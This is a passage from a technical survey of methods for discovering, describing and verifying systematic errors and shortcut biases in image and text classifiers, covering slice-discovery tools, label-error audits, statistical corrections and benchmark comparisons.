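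Some keywords are also wrong as descriptions but useful as clues, once people work out what they mean. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from homes in many countries, along with each household's income. The captioning model captioned a photograph of a wardrobe in a Tanzanian home with an income of $32 a month "the cave is full of surprises". Kim and colleagues looked at the photographs and worked out that wardrobes in poorer homes often stand in dark places that look like caves. "Window" was a keyword for images with artificial frost because they look like views through a frozen window.

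The ant example is less clear. The classifier was a version of CLIP, and it often called ants on flowers "bee". But "bee" was also a keyword for these images, with a score of 0.99, though all of them were labelled "ant". The captioning model, also built on CLIP, may have made the same mistake, or some of the photographs may really show bees. When "bee" appeared as a keyword for images labelled "fly", the team concluded that the labels were wrong. A developer can't tell from the keyword alone which explanation is right.

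A good name is still useful for repairing the model. Once the researchers had the keywords, they used CLIP to guess each training image's group from phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", then trained a model with group DRO using those guesses. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, slightly higher than with the true group labels (89.9% and 90.0%). The repair was only partly automatic, because the researchers had sorted the keywords into land and water backgrounds and already knew that this distinction mattered.

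The keywords also changed after a repair. "Man" was no longer a keyword for a CelebA classifier trained with group DRO, and the score of "seagull" among landbirds fell from 3.10 to 1.85. A developer can therefore run B2T again on the repaired model to see whether a bias has shrunk.

### From keywords to sentences

Describing a text classifier's errors doesn't require a captioning model because the inputs are already words. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) looks for patterns of words that distinguish a model's wrong predictions from its correct ones. Its method, PREMISE, chooses patterns by the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Each pattern adds to that description, so it is worth including only if it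 accounts for enough errors to make the description shorter overall. This keeps the list short and discourages redundant patterns. In tests with planted patterns, PREMISE recovered them even when the vocabulary was large and the data were highly imbalanced.

A pattern of words can't easily express an idea that people phrase in many ways, such as "negative reviews that praise the acting". *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) uses two large language models to write descriptions like this. One, the explainer, proposes a description of a group of errors. The other, the evaluator, checks which examples the description fits, and the explainer uses the result to write a more precise version. For instance, if the first description were "negative reviews", the check would show that it also fits many reviews outside the group, and the explainer would have to narrow it.

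This loop guards against vague descriptions, which language models often produce when asked to summarise a list, but irrelevant descriptions could still pass the evaluator's check. For example, if the errors in a group all happen to be long reviews, "long reviews" could pass even if length has no effect on the classifier. In Menon and Srivastava's tests with people, users interpreted the biases over 25% more effectively (in relative terms) from sentences than from example errors.

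LADDER, a method for image classifiers, turns hypotheses about a model's failures into guessed attributes for the images. It uses these attributes to reduce errors across all the biases it finds, without human labels for them. It treats the biases together because a fix aimed only at the worst group often increases errors in others. In tests on six datasets of ordinary and medical images, with more than 200 classifiers, LADDER consistently did better than earlier methods.

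According to Konforti and colleagues, HiBug2 first generates a list of attributes that characterise the dataset, then measures the model's performance on combinations of them. Each slice therefore has a description from the start, such as "cat, outdoors, at night", and nobody has to interpret a cluster afterwards. But like CB-SLICE, HiBug2 can't describe a bias that involves something missing from its list.

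Konforti and colleagues also tested how well HiBug2's slices matched planted groups. Their measure was precision-at-10, the share of the ten most typical members of the best-matching slice that belong to the planted group. On ordinary networks, HiBug2 scored about the same as Domino on CelebA (0.60 against 0.61), better on the digit-adding task (0.55 against 0.44) and much worse on Waterbirds (0.25 against 0.53). So a clear description doesn't guarantee that the slice contains the right examples.

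### Words from radiologists' reports

Captioning models trained on ordinary photographs work poorly on X-rays. When Kim and colleagues tried B2T on chest images, the captions included "broken nose". However, hospitals already have text that radiologists wrote about their images.

*A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to use this text. The framework uses BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, to embed each X-ray's image, report and metadata (such as the view angle). It then combines the three embeddings with equal weight and looks for slices.

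To describe a slice, the framework compares the words in its texts with those for correctly classified images of the same class. It measures each word by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare across the collection, and ranks the words by

average TF-IDF in the error slice − average TF-IDF in the correct images

The comparison uses the same class because otherwise the top word might be the name of the disease. The framework then checks each word against the images with a score like B2T's.

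Liu and colleagues planted three kinds of failure in classifiers for chest X-rays. In the first, medical devices such as tubes were more common in patients without a collapsed lung, the opposite of the usual chest-drain shortcut. In the second, only 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart were side views. In the third, they flipped the labels of 30% of the frontal X-rays that showed any abnormality. They repeated each test 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. The table shows the average precision-at-10.

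| What the embedding contains | Devices | Side views | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images, reports and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| No slices (share among all errors) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Adding information did not always help, since the full combination was no better than images alone for devices and worse for flipped labels. The best result, 0.91 for side views from metadata, is the least surprising because the metadata record the view directly. All the figures except those in the bottom row are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported the best of up to five slices in each run, and a developer who didn't know the planted group couldn't make that choice.

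The words were more consistent than the slices. "Tube" and "line" appeared for the devices, and "lateral" for the side views. For the flipped labels, the framework consistently returned "portable", while the same analysis without slices gave only "normal". Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so "portable" pointed to the right group, but a developer who didn't know this might have blamed the machine.

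### Biases in the describing model

In B2T and Domino, one model makes the errors and another model describes them in words. Konforti and colleagues object that these words are only indirectly connected to how the first model reaches its answers. The classifier affects B2T's keywords only through which images it misclassifies. Any visible feature more common among the misclassified images can score well, even one the classifier ignores.

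Describing errors through image captions can hide a failure altogether. In the digit-adding task, CB-SLICE found that the model systematically read a 3 on the right as a 2, and so gave the sum of two 3s as 5. An accurate caption of such an image would mention two 3s but not that the model had read one of them as a 2.

The describing model can also add its own biases. Eyuboglu and colleagues acknowledge this about Domino, whose embeddings come from images and text on the web, and ask whether it might overlook failures that affect underrepresented groups. Konforti and colleagues give an example from a classifier that predicts a person's sex in CelebA images. For one slice of misclassified women, B2T produced the keyword "native" and Domino produced "man". Konforti and colleagues call both explanations incorrect and warn that they could misdirect a repair. A developer who believed "native" might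 collect more photographs of Indigenous women, although nothing in the classifier's behaviour suggested that ethnicity was involved.

The word "man" may have a simpler explanation than social bias. The classifier has only two classes, so it must have misclassified these women as men. Domino subtracts the average embedding of women from the slice's average embedding, which leaves the direction in which these women differ from the average woman. If they have short hair or wear no make-up, that direction could easily lie close to "man" in CLIP's embedding space, and the word would only repeat the classifier's mistake.

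It is also only one slice, and it matched none of the planted groups, so there was no known answer to check the explanations against. The example shows that such descriptions can mislead, but not how often they do. Kim and colleagues tested the risk in a limited way by running B2T with five captioning models. All five produced "man" for blond people, "forest" for waterbirds and "beach" for landbirds, while only one produced "rainforest". Such agreement makes an accidental keyword less likely, but it can't rule out a bias that all the captioning models learned from similar web data.

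### Words tied to the model's own computation

CB-SLICE takes its keywords from the model's own concepts, so it doesn't need an outside describer. It can also show whether the model predicted each concept correctly, which a caption can't. The errors in one slice of blond men had the same cause as those on the pairs of ones that weren't red. The model recognised the concepts but had rarely seen them together. Only about 1.5% of the men had blond hair and no big nose, compared with about 22% of the women.

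This approach requires training a concept bottleneck model with a label for each concept on every training image. Most datasets don't have these labels. B2T needs only the existing classifier's predictions, and captioning CelebA's 19,867 validation images took about half an hour on a single graphics card.

Developers can generate the concept labels automatically, as Konforti and colleagues did for a dataset of cats and dogs. But *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) notes that methods of this kind take the labels from CLIP. They therefore still depend on an outside model, and the concept model learns CLIP's mistakes during training.

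Yamauchi and colleagues propose a different solution that works on ordinary classifiers. Their method, FaithTrace, still uses CLIP to connect words with images, but it ranks phrases by their effect on the classifier. It first fits a linear map from the classifier's embedding to CLIP's. For each candidate phrase t, it uses this map to find the direction v_t in the classifier's embedding that most increases an image's similarity to the phrase. The phrase's influence on the predicted class c is then

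∇g_c(z) · v_t

where z is the image's embedding in the classifier, g_c is the raw score of class c and v_t has length 1. This is the rate at which the score rises as the embedding moves towards the phrase. A phrase can fit the image perfectly and have no influence, if the classifier doesn't use what it describes.

In one example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. Two methods that choose phrases by similarity gave generic descriptions of birds, such as "bird in motion". FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat", the kind of background shortcut a developer would want to find. Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands.

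Yamauchi and colleagues also tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified images for each of five networks. For a standard 50-layer network, fewer than 1% of its phrases had a negative influence, meaning they counted against the answer they were supposed to explain. The share was 18% and 25% for the two methods based on similarity, and 71% for phrases chosen at random. FaithTrace's low figure is partly guaranteed, because it picks phrases using the same influence score as the test. The 71% is more informative, because language models had written all the candidate phrases to be relevant to the predicted class. Most of them still counted against that class, so a plausible explanation of an error can easily be wrong.

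FaithTrace needs access to the classifier's internal features and gradients, which a company that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't have. It also explains one image at a time, using 130 candidate phrases for each prediction. To describe a group of errors, a developer would have to run it on every image in the group and look for phrases that recur. For example, "wetland habitat" explains why the model mistook one jay for a heron, but it would be evidence of a systematic bias only if the same phrase recurred for other birds mistaken for herons.

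## How can a real bias be told apart from label errors, chance and hard examples?

A group of confident errors may not come from a shortcut, even if it has a convincing description. The labels may be wrong, a search through many groups may have found one with many errors by chance, or the examples may be hard for any model. It is best to check the labels first, because wrong labels are common among confident errors and a person can often spot them by looking.

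### Wrong labels

A good model will confidently contradict a wrong label, and programs that look for label errors rely on this. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched the test sets of ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. For each example they computed

margin = p(recorded label) − highest p of any other class

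which is close to −1 when a model is almost certain of a different answer. They flagged the examples with the lowest margins and showed them to five crowd workers each (only a random sample, for the two largest datasets). A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share varied widely. It was 15 of 100 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 2,916 of 5,440 for ImageNet and 275 of 307 for AudioSet (sound clips). At least 3.3% of all labels in an average test set were wrong, and 5.8% in ImageNet. For about half of the 2,916 ImageNet labels counted as wrong, most workers preferred the model's answer. The rest were counted as wrong because workers accepted both labels, rejected both or couldn't agree.

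Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, started from a model's errors instead. Five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large network made on 20,000 ImageNet images. In 298 cases (44%), the network was right, the image was unclear or the label was faulty. The reviewers attributed about 52 of the other 378 (13.8%) to spurious correlations, or about one in 13 of all the apparent mistakes. They reviewed errors at every level of confidence, so the share among high-confidence errors could be different.

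In the newest audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and rejected about 12% of the original labels, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. But a model can also be wrong when the label is. On images where the old and new labels differed, the ten models they tested matched the new labels only 29% to 46% of the time. Label errors tend to occur on difficult images, so a developer who finds a wrong label still has to check the model's answer.

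Label errors that share a cause can look like a bias. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 12.3% of ImageNet's wildlife images have the wrong label. The kit fox is a species, but 92% of the images labelled "kit fox" show young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also a word for a young fox. A model that correctly told these species apart would seem to fail on almost the whole class, and a developer might conclude that it can't recognise young kit foxes. Another class contains dozens of photographs of domestic ferrets, which are a different species, taken inside houses, and errors on these could easily look like a background shortcut.

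The same can happen with the 1,000 waterbird photographs from the first section. Suppose the validation set also contains 20 photographs of landbirds on land, all mislabelled "waterbird", and the model classifies them all as landbirds with high confidence.

| | Original | With 20 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs on land | 50 | 70 |
| Errors on land | 30 (60%) | 50 (71%) |
| Confident errors | 28 | 48 |
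| Confident errors on land | 24 (86%) | 44 (92%) |

The model hasn't changed and its 20 new answers are correct, but the shortcut now looks stronger. A higher confidence threshold would probably make this worse. In the mislabelled photographs, both the bird and the background point to "landbird", so the model is likely to be more confident on them than on a real waterbird on land. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some landbirds in the Waterbirds benchmark itself are labelled "waterbird" because the species have similar names.

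Text datasets are no cleaner. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took samples from 15 benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one language model got wrong. In most of the benchmarks, bad questions or wrong answer keys caused more than half of the failures. Removing them exposed a real pattern in which several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

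When labels are subjective, there may be no agreed answer to check them against. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits a dataset in which people chose the better of two AI responses. One AI judge confirmed 191 label errors in the test set, but only 38 remained when three judges had to agree.

Reviewing only the errors also makes the corrected accuracy too high, because reviewers can reclassify errors as correct but can't find cases where the model and the label agree on a wrong answer. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their reviewers could also see the network's answer and confidence, which may have swayed them. A developer can reduce both problems by including some predictions that match their labels and hiding the model's answers.

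### Measuring the whole group

Even with perfect labels, a list of errors makes a group look worse than it is, because it leaves out the examples the model got right. In the zebra example from Plumb and colleagues, an accuracy of 90% can look like 0%. To find the true accuracy, the developer has to write down a description of the group, collect new photographs that fit it without looking at the model's answers, and measure the accuracy on all of them.

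*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) defines a bug as a group of images for which the model's failure rate, over all images that fit the group's description, is far above its usual rate. In their tool, AdaVision, a user types a description such as "stop sign", CLIP retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion, and the user marks the model's answers as right or wrong. The tool then looks for more images like the failures. This finds errors quickly, but the collected images are not a fair sample of the group. On unseen images from the groups that users had found, one classifier was still right 72.6% of the time.

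Fresh data also tests whether a developer has described a group of errors correctly. If the description is wrong, the model should misclassify new examples that fit it at about the usual rate. The comparison examples should come from the same source as the new ones, because photographs from the web, for example, may be harder than the validation set for reasons unrelated to the description.

### Chance

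Anyone who checks enough groups will find some with a high error rate. Suppose a model errs at random on 5% of photographs, and a developer looks at groups of 40. The expected number of errors in a group is two. The probability of six or more is

P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(40 − k), for k from 6 to 40

which is about 0.014. A group with six errors fails three times as often as average, and a binomial test on that group alone would call it significant. But if the developer has checked 200 groups, about three of them will look this bad by chance.

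The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 200 groups, the level becomes 0.00025, and a group of 40 examples needs at least nine errors to be significant. The model misclassified 30 of the 50 photographs of waterbirds on land. At the overall error rate of 4.9%, the probability of at least that many errors by chance is about 10⁻²⁶, well below that level.

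This correction requires knowing how many groups the search considered. A clustering algorithm may return 25 slices, but it selected them from an enormous number of possible slices and favoured those with many errors. Correcting for only 25 tests on the same data would therefore let far too many chance findings pass as real biases.

To avoid this problem, the developer can split the data before the search, find and describe the slices on one part, and test them on the other, where their errors had no influence on the choice. The correction then only has to account for the 25 slices tested, so each needs a p-value below 0.002. A slice that looked bad by luck should return to about 5% errors. However, splitting leaves few examples of small groups. Half of the worked example contains only about 25 waterbirds on land, and a weaker bias in a group that size could easily fail the test.

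### Rare and hard examples

A group can fail consistently on fresh, correctly labelled data without a shortcut. Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 real mistakes by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Confusion between similar classes | 64.0% |
| An object outside the 1,000 classes that resembles one of them | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% |

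These causes can be hard to tell apart. In one case, the network classified a hammer as a shovel. The ten most similar training images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set stood upright or was outdoors. The network may have used the setting as a shortcut, or it may have been trained on too few hammers like this one.

One way to tell a bias from a lack of examples is to look for the opposite error. If the network treats an upright position outdoors as evidence for "shovel", it should also call other upright tools shovels, and it should do worse on shovels lying on a workbench. Rarity alone doesn't predict this. Another way is to test a group that is equally rare but has no misleading feature, such as waterbirds photographed against a plain wall. If the model does well on these, a lack of examples is probably not the main reason it fails on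 waterbirds on land.

If an image is intrinsically hard, other models and people should struggle with it too. Volkov and colleagues marked images in which the object can be identified only by reading text. On these, a standard ImageNet classifier was about 7 percentage points less accurate than on single-label images overall, while a model trained on images with captions was 7 points more accurate. This suggests the images are not hard in themselves. Toys, drawings and other artificial versions of objects lowered the accuracy of all ten models, which is more consistent with difficulty than with bias. But models often learn from similar data and can therefore share a bias, so a comparison with people is more informative. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that a person who knew the classes would find about 41% of the real mistakes obviously wrong.

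### Changing only the suspected feature

The most direct test of a shortcut is to change only the suspected feature and see whether the model's answer changes. This is easy with the composite images in Waterbirds, but in an ordinary photograph someone first has to separate the bird from its background. For *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), it took an annotator a little over four hours to roughly mark the birds in 287 images, and a detector trained on these then located the birds in the full training set.

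Suppose the developer in the worked example edits all 50 images of waterbirds on land to put the birds on water. The model now correctly classifies 28 of the 30 images it had misclassified and makes one new error. If the background had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 1 would occur about once in ten million tries. The developer should also paste the birds onto different land backgrounds. If that corrects many errors too, the editing is responsible rather than the water.

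A generative model can make such changes when no cut-out is available. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes a feature, creates or edits images to test it, and revises its hypothesis if the scores don't match. The agent found that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In another test, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their "educational settings". New images showed that the model relied on a child playing with the bear. Classrooms usually contain children, so adding a classroom had also added children.

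### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine most of these checks in one automated procedure for text classifiers. Their main test uses the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, with the labels "follows", "contradicts" and "neither". UNMASK takes its hypotheses from the training text, not from a model's errors, but its later steps would work for a hypothesis from either source:

1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word".
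2. The program removes duplicates and faulty code, which reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. It tests each pattern against each label on 70% of the examples, then repeats the test on the other 30%. The ten best patterns go forward.
4. It checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong.
5. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model works out the label without being told what it should be.
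6. The program measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. It confirms a pattern if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

Step 3 uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that an association at least as strong as the one observed between a pattern and a label would arise by chance. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would pass at the 0.05 level even if no pattern were related to any label. UNMASK corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/516, and accepts the first k associations. This limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5%. The method is less strict than Bonferroni's correction, which limits the probability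 of accepting any false finding.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older text networks, BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. The fall shown is for BERT.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Fall (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
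| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "Is" or "there" in the first, "no" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.4 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

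UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. All ten had passed step 4 for both networks, so error rates alone would have implicated four patterns in RoBERTa that the rewriting test did not confirm. This is a good reason to change the feature instead of relying on where the errors fall.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both networks, but the result is inconclusive. BERT's average fall was larger than for two of the patterns in the table that passed. The test had only 27 pairs, and by the paper's own estimate it had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in its data. That principle is right, but this case doesn't establish it, and a developer should not treat the pattern as harmless.

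The rewriting is also imperfect. In one example, the second sentence denied that temples in Nepal could take the form of a pagoda, because no one knew how to build them. The rewritten version used "cannot" and "unknown" instead. Neither word is on UNMASK's list of negations, so the code accepted the change, but a network that responds to negation in general would still detect the negation, making the measured effect too small. Other edits make the measured effect too large. A human reviewer found that 5 of 50 rewritten MultiNLI examples no longer clearly had the original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". A network should be less sure of a contradiction after such a change. When several patterns occur together, UNMASK usually removes them all at once, so the fall in confidence is an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern.

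Confirming a pattern doesn't show how much harm it does. UNMASK confirmed the word-overlap pattern for both BERT and RoBERTa, but on a separate set of sentence pairs designed to make overlap misleading, BERT was correct on about 10% and RoBERTa on about 81%.

Confirming that a model uses a pattern doesn't show that it is wrong to do so, and someone still has to decide which features are legitimate. On CivilComments, the largest effect came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". These are reasonable evidence of toxicity, unlike the mentions of religion and race that UNMASK also confirmed. On two sets of film reviews, it confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, which were all words of praise or criticism. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words are part of what the task measures. But the rewritten reviews had to keep the same sentiment, so the result may only mean that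 the network could still detect that sentiment from the rest of the text.

### A checking procedure

For a suspected bias, the cheapest checks come first:

1. Before searching for groups, set aside part of the labelled data.
2. Relabel the confident errors, mixed with some correct predictions, without showing reviewers the model's answers. Use an expert if the classes are hard to tell apart.
3. Describe the group precisely enough that someone who hasn't seen the errors can decide what belongs in it.
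4. Measure the error rate on every matching example in the reserved data, or on newly collected ones, and compare it with the rest of the class. Correct for the number of descriptions tested.
5. Count similar examples in the training data, see whether people also find the group hard, and look for the opposite error in other classes.
6. Change only the suspected feature, make a control edit that leaves it in place, and compare the model's answers. If there are too few examples to detect a plausible effect, record the result as inconclusive.

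## How often do these methods find a real bias?

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's biases, so a developer who runs a slice discovery method can't tell what it missed. Researchers therefore test these methods on models they have deliberately trained to do badly on a chosen group, such as men with blond hair. They then check whether the method finds that group without being given the group labels.

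### Scoring a search

Most tests use precision-at-10, the share of a slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted group. Only the best-matching slice counts, so a method can score higher by luck. If 5% of the photographs belong to the planted group, ten random photographs would score 0.05 on average, but the best of ten such sets would score at least 0.2 about 59% of the time.

Precision-at-10 doesn't measure how much of the group a slice covers. Plumb and colleagues cite tests of Domino in which the planted groups were people wearing glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people. The top images showed men wearing glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. These images can all count as correct, yet a developer who saw them might wrongly conclude that the model had a gender bias.

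Their own measures take coverage into account. They use the term blind spot for a coherent group on which a model does much worse. A slice belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of its members come from it, and a method covers a blind spot if the slices that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its members. Then

discovery rate = blind spots covered / blind spots planted

false discovery rate = slices that belong to no blind spot / slices examined

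Suppose a blind spot contains 200 photographs. A method returns one slice of 40 photographs, and 36 of them, including the top ten, come from the blind spot. Precision-at-10 is 1.0, but the discovery rate is 0 because the slice covers only 18% of the blind spot.

Calculating the false discovery rate requires a complete list of the model's failures, which in practice is available only for artificial data. Plumb and colleagues also leave out any model on which a method found nothing, so their rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

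### The Domino benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and at least one planted slice. The data were celebrity faces, ImageNet photographs, chest X-rays and 12-second recordings of brain activity. A setting counted only if the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower inside the slice than outside it.

| Type of slice | How the researchers planted it | Settings |
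|---|---|---|
| Correlation | They made the label correlate with another attribute, at a strength of 0.2 to 0.8 | 706 |
| Noisy label | They gave 1% to 30% of the slice wrong labels | 327 |
| Rare | They reduced a subclass to 1% to 10% of its class | 202 |

Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%. On photographs, it ranked the slice's exact name first in 35% of cases. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give developers a false sense of security, which is a reasonable worry because Domino missed almost two thirds of the slices.

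On rare and noisy label slices in photographs, Domino's average precision-at-10 was 0.64, about twice that of the next-best method. On correlation slices in photographs, however, it did worse than the simplest method in the benchmark, the confusion matrix, which sorts examples by true label and predicted class and treats each cell as a slice. The confusion matrix also did well on correlation slices in the medical data. This counts against Domino because correlation slices are the type that shortcuts produce, and they make up 57% of the benchmark.

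The worked example with 1,000 waterbirds shows how this can happen. The 49 misclassified birds make up one cell of the confusion matrix, and 30 of them are on land, so ten picked at random would score about 0.6. Of the 28 confident errors, 24 are on land, so ten picked at random from those would score about 0.86. The list of confident errors is already a good slice without clustering, which would improve it little.

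A trained model may also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method gets no credit for finding them. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore ran further tests with simulated predictions. For photographs, these were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it, with the remaining errors scattered at random. Most methods scored higher here, so Domino's 36% success rate on trained models may understate how often it finds a failure, planted or not. But the simulated failures were probably also more severe than the trained models' failures, which would make them easier to find.

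Yu and colleagues later used 886 publicly available settings from the same benchmark to test their own method, MCSD. The table shows precision-at-10 as a percentage.

| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

All four methods did better on noisy labels than on correlations, so a high average on this benchmark doesn't mean that a method is good at finding shortcuts.

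### SpotCheck

PlaneSpot's last place is surprising because it came first in SpotCheck, a test that Plumb and colleagues designed alongside it. SpotCheck generates simple images of coloured shapes and text, and trains networks to detect whether an image contains a square. It creates blind spots by mislabelling every training image that has a certain combination of features, such as a speckled background, a striped orange square and some text. The networks were about 99% accurate outside their blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

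Plumb and colleagues trained 100 such networks, with one to three blind spots each. They then ran a similar test on COCO, a large set of photographs of everyday scenes with the objects labelled. They trained 90 networks to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, with blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". They included only the 65 networks that learned all the intended blind spots. Because real photographs are harder, they lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%.

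| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

(Barlow divides the data with a decision tree.)

The best method missed more than half of the blind spots in photographs, even though a slice could now count as a match when up to half of its images were irrelevant. Domino overtook Spotlight on COCO partly because it uses CLIP, which was trained on photographs and is less suited to drawings of squares. COCO has no false discovery rate because the networks may have had other, unknown blind spots.

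### Several blind spots, narrow ones and tuning

All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had more of them. Plumb and colleagues note that the Domino benchmark used models with a single planted failure, so its results may be too optimistic for models with several.

The methods often merged two blind spots into one slice. Among the blind spots that PlaneSpot failed to cover, an average of 57% of the images were in merged slices. Plumb and colleagues inspected PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for the ten networks with the most merging, and in eight the blind spots were easy to tell apart by eye. In those eight, the clustering step caused the merging, and a developer who looked at the map could have separated the blind spots better.

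Narrow blind spots were also harder to find. On synthetic images, every method except Spotlight found fewer blind spots as their definitions grew from five features to seven, and on COCO all four did worse on blind spots like "elephants with people" than on those like "zebras". Domino did better than PlaneSpot on COCO networks with one broad blind spot but worse on those with several. All the methods had trouble with blind spots that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

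The settings of a method mattered about as much as the choice of method. Plumb and colleagues tuned each one on 20 additional networks whose blind spots they knew:

| Method | Setting | Lowest discovery rate | Highest discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Weight on confidence | 57% | 95% |
| Spotlight | Minimum size of a region | 48% | 88% |
| Domino | Error weight γ | 48% | 72% |
| Barlow | Depth of the decision tree | 7% | 48% |

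A developer with an ordinary model doesn't know its blind spots and so can't use them to tune a method. The methods would therefore probably do worse in practice than in the main SpotCheck results. There may also be no single best setting. Spotlight had the same average discovery rate whether its minimum size was 1% or 2% of the data, but the two settings differed considerably in how well they found broad and narrow blind spots.

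### The CB-SLICE comparison

In 2026, Konforti and colleagues ran the most recent of these comparisons on four datasets, each with two known failures. They had to rebuild the Waterbirds validation set because the official one has balanced backgrounds, which reveal the bias the methods are supposed to find.

The rebuilt set has 3,696 images and restores the training proportions, with only 44 waterbirds on land. (The main text describes these images as coming from the training set, but the group counts fit the appendix, which describes merging the official validation and test sets.) The change makes the search much harder because fewer of the errors point to the bias. Given the accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report for an ordinary network, about 93% of its errors on the official set would be on bias-conflicting images, compared with about 44% on the rebuilt set.

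The table shows results for concept bottleneck models whose two parts the team trained one after the other. The first number is precision-at-10, and the second is the share of the whole matched slice that belongs to the known group. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Adding digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
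| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

CB-SLICE has a large lead on most of these measures, but some of that lead comes from how the test works. CB-SLICE searches only the errors, where the known groups are much more common. The test also counts only each method's best match, and CB-SLICE returned 16 slices on CelebA, while Domino and Spotlight returned two each.

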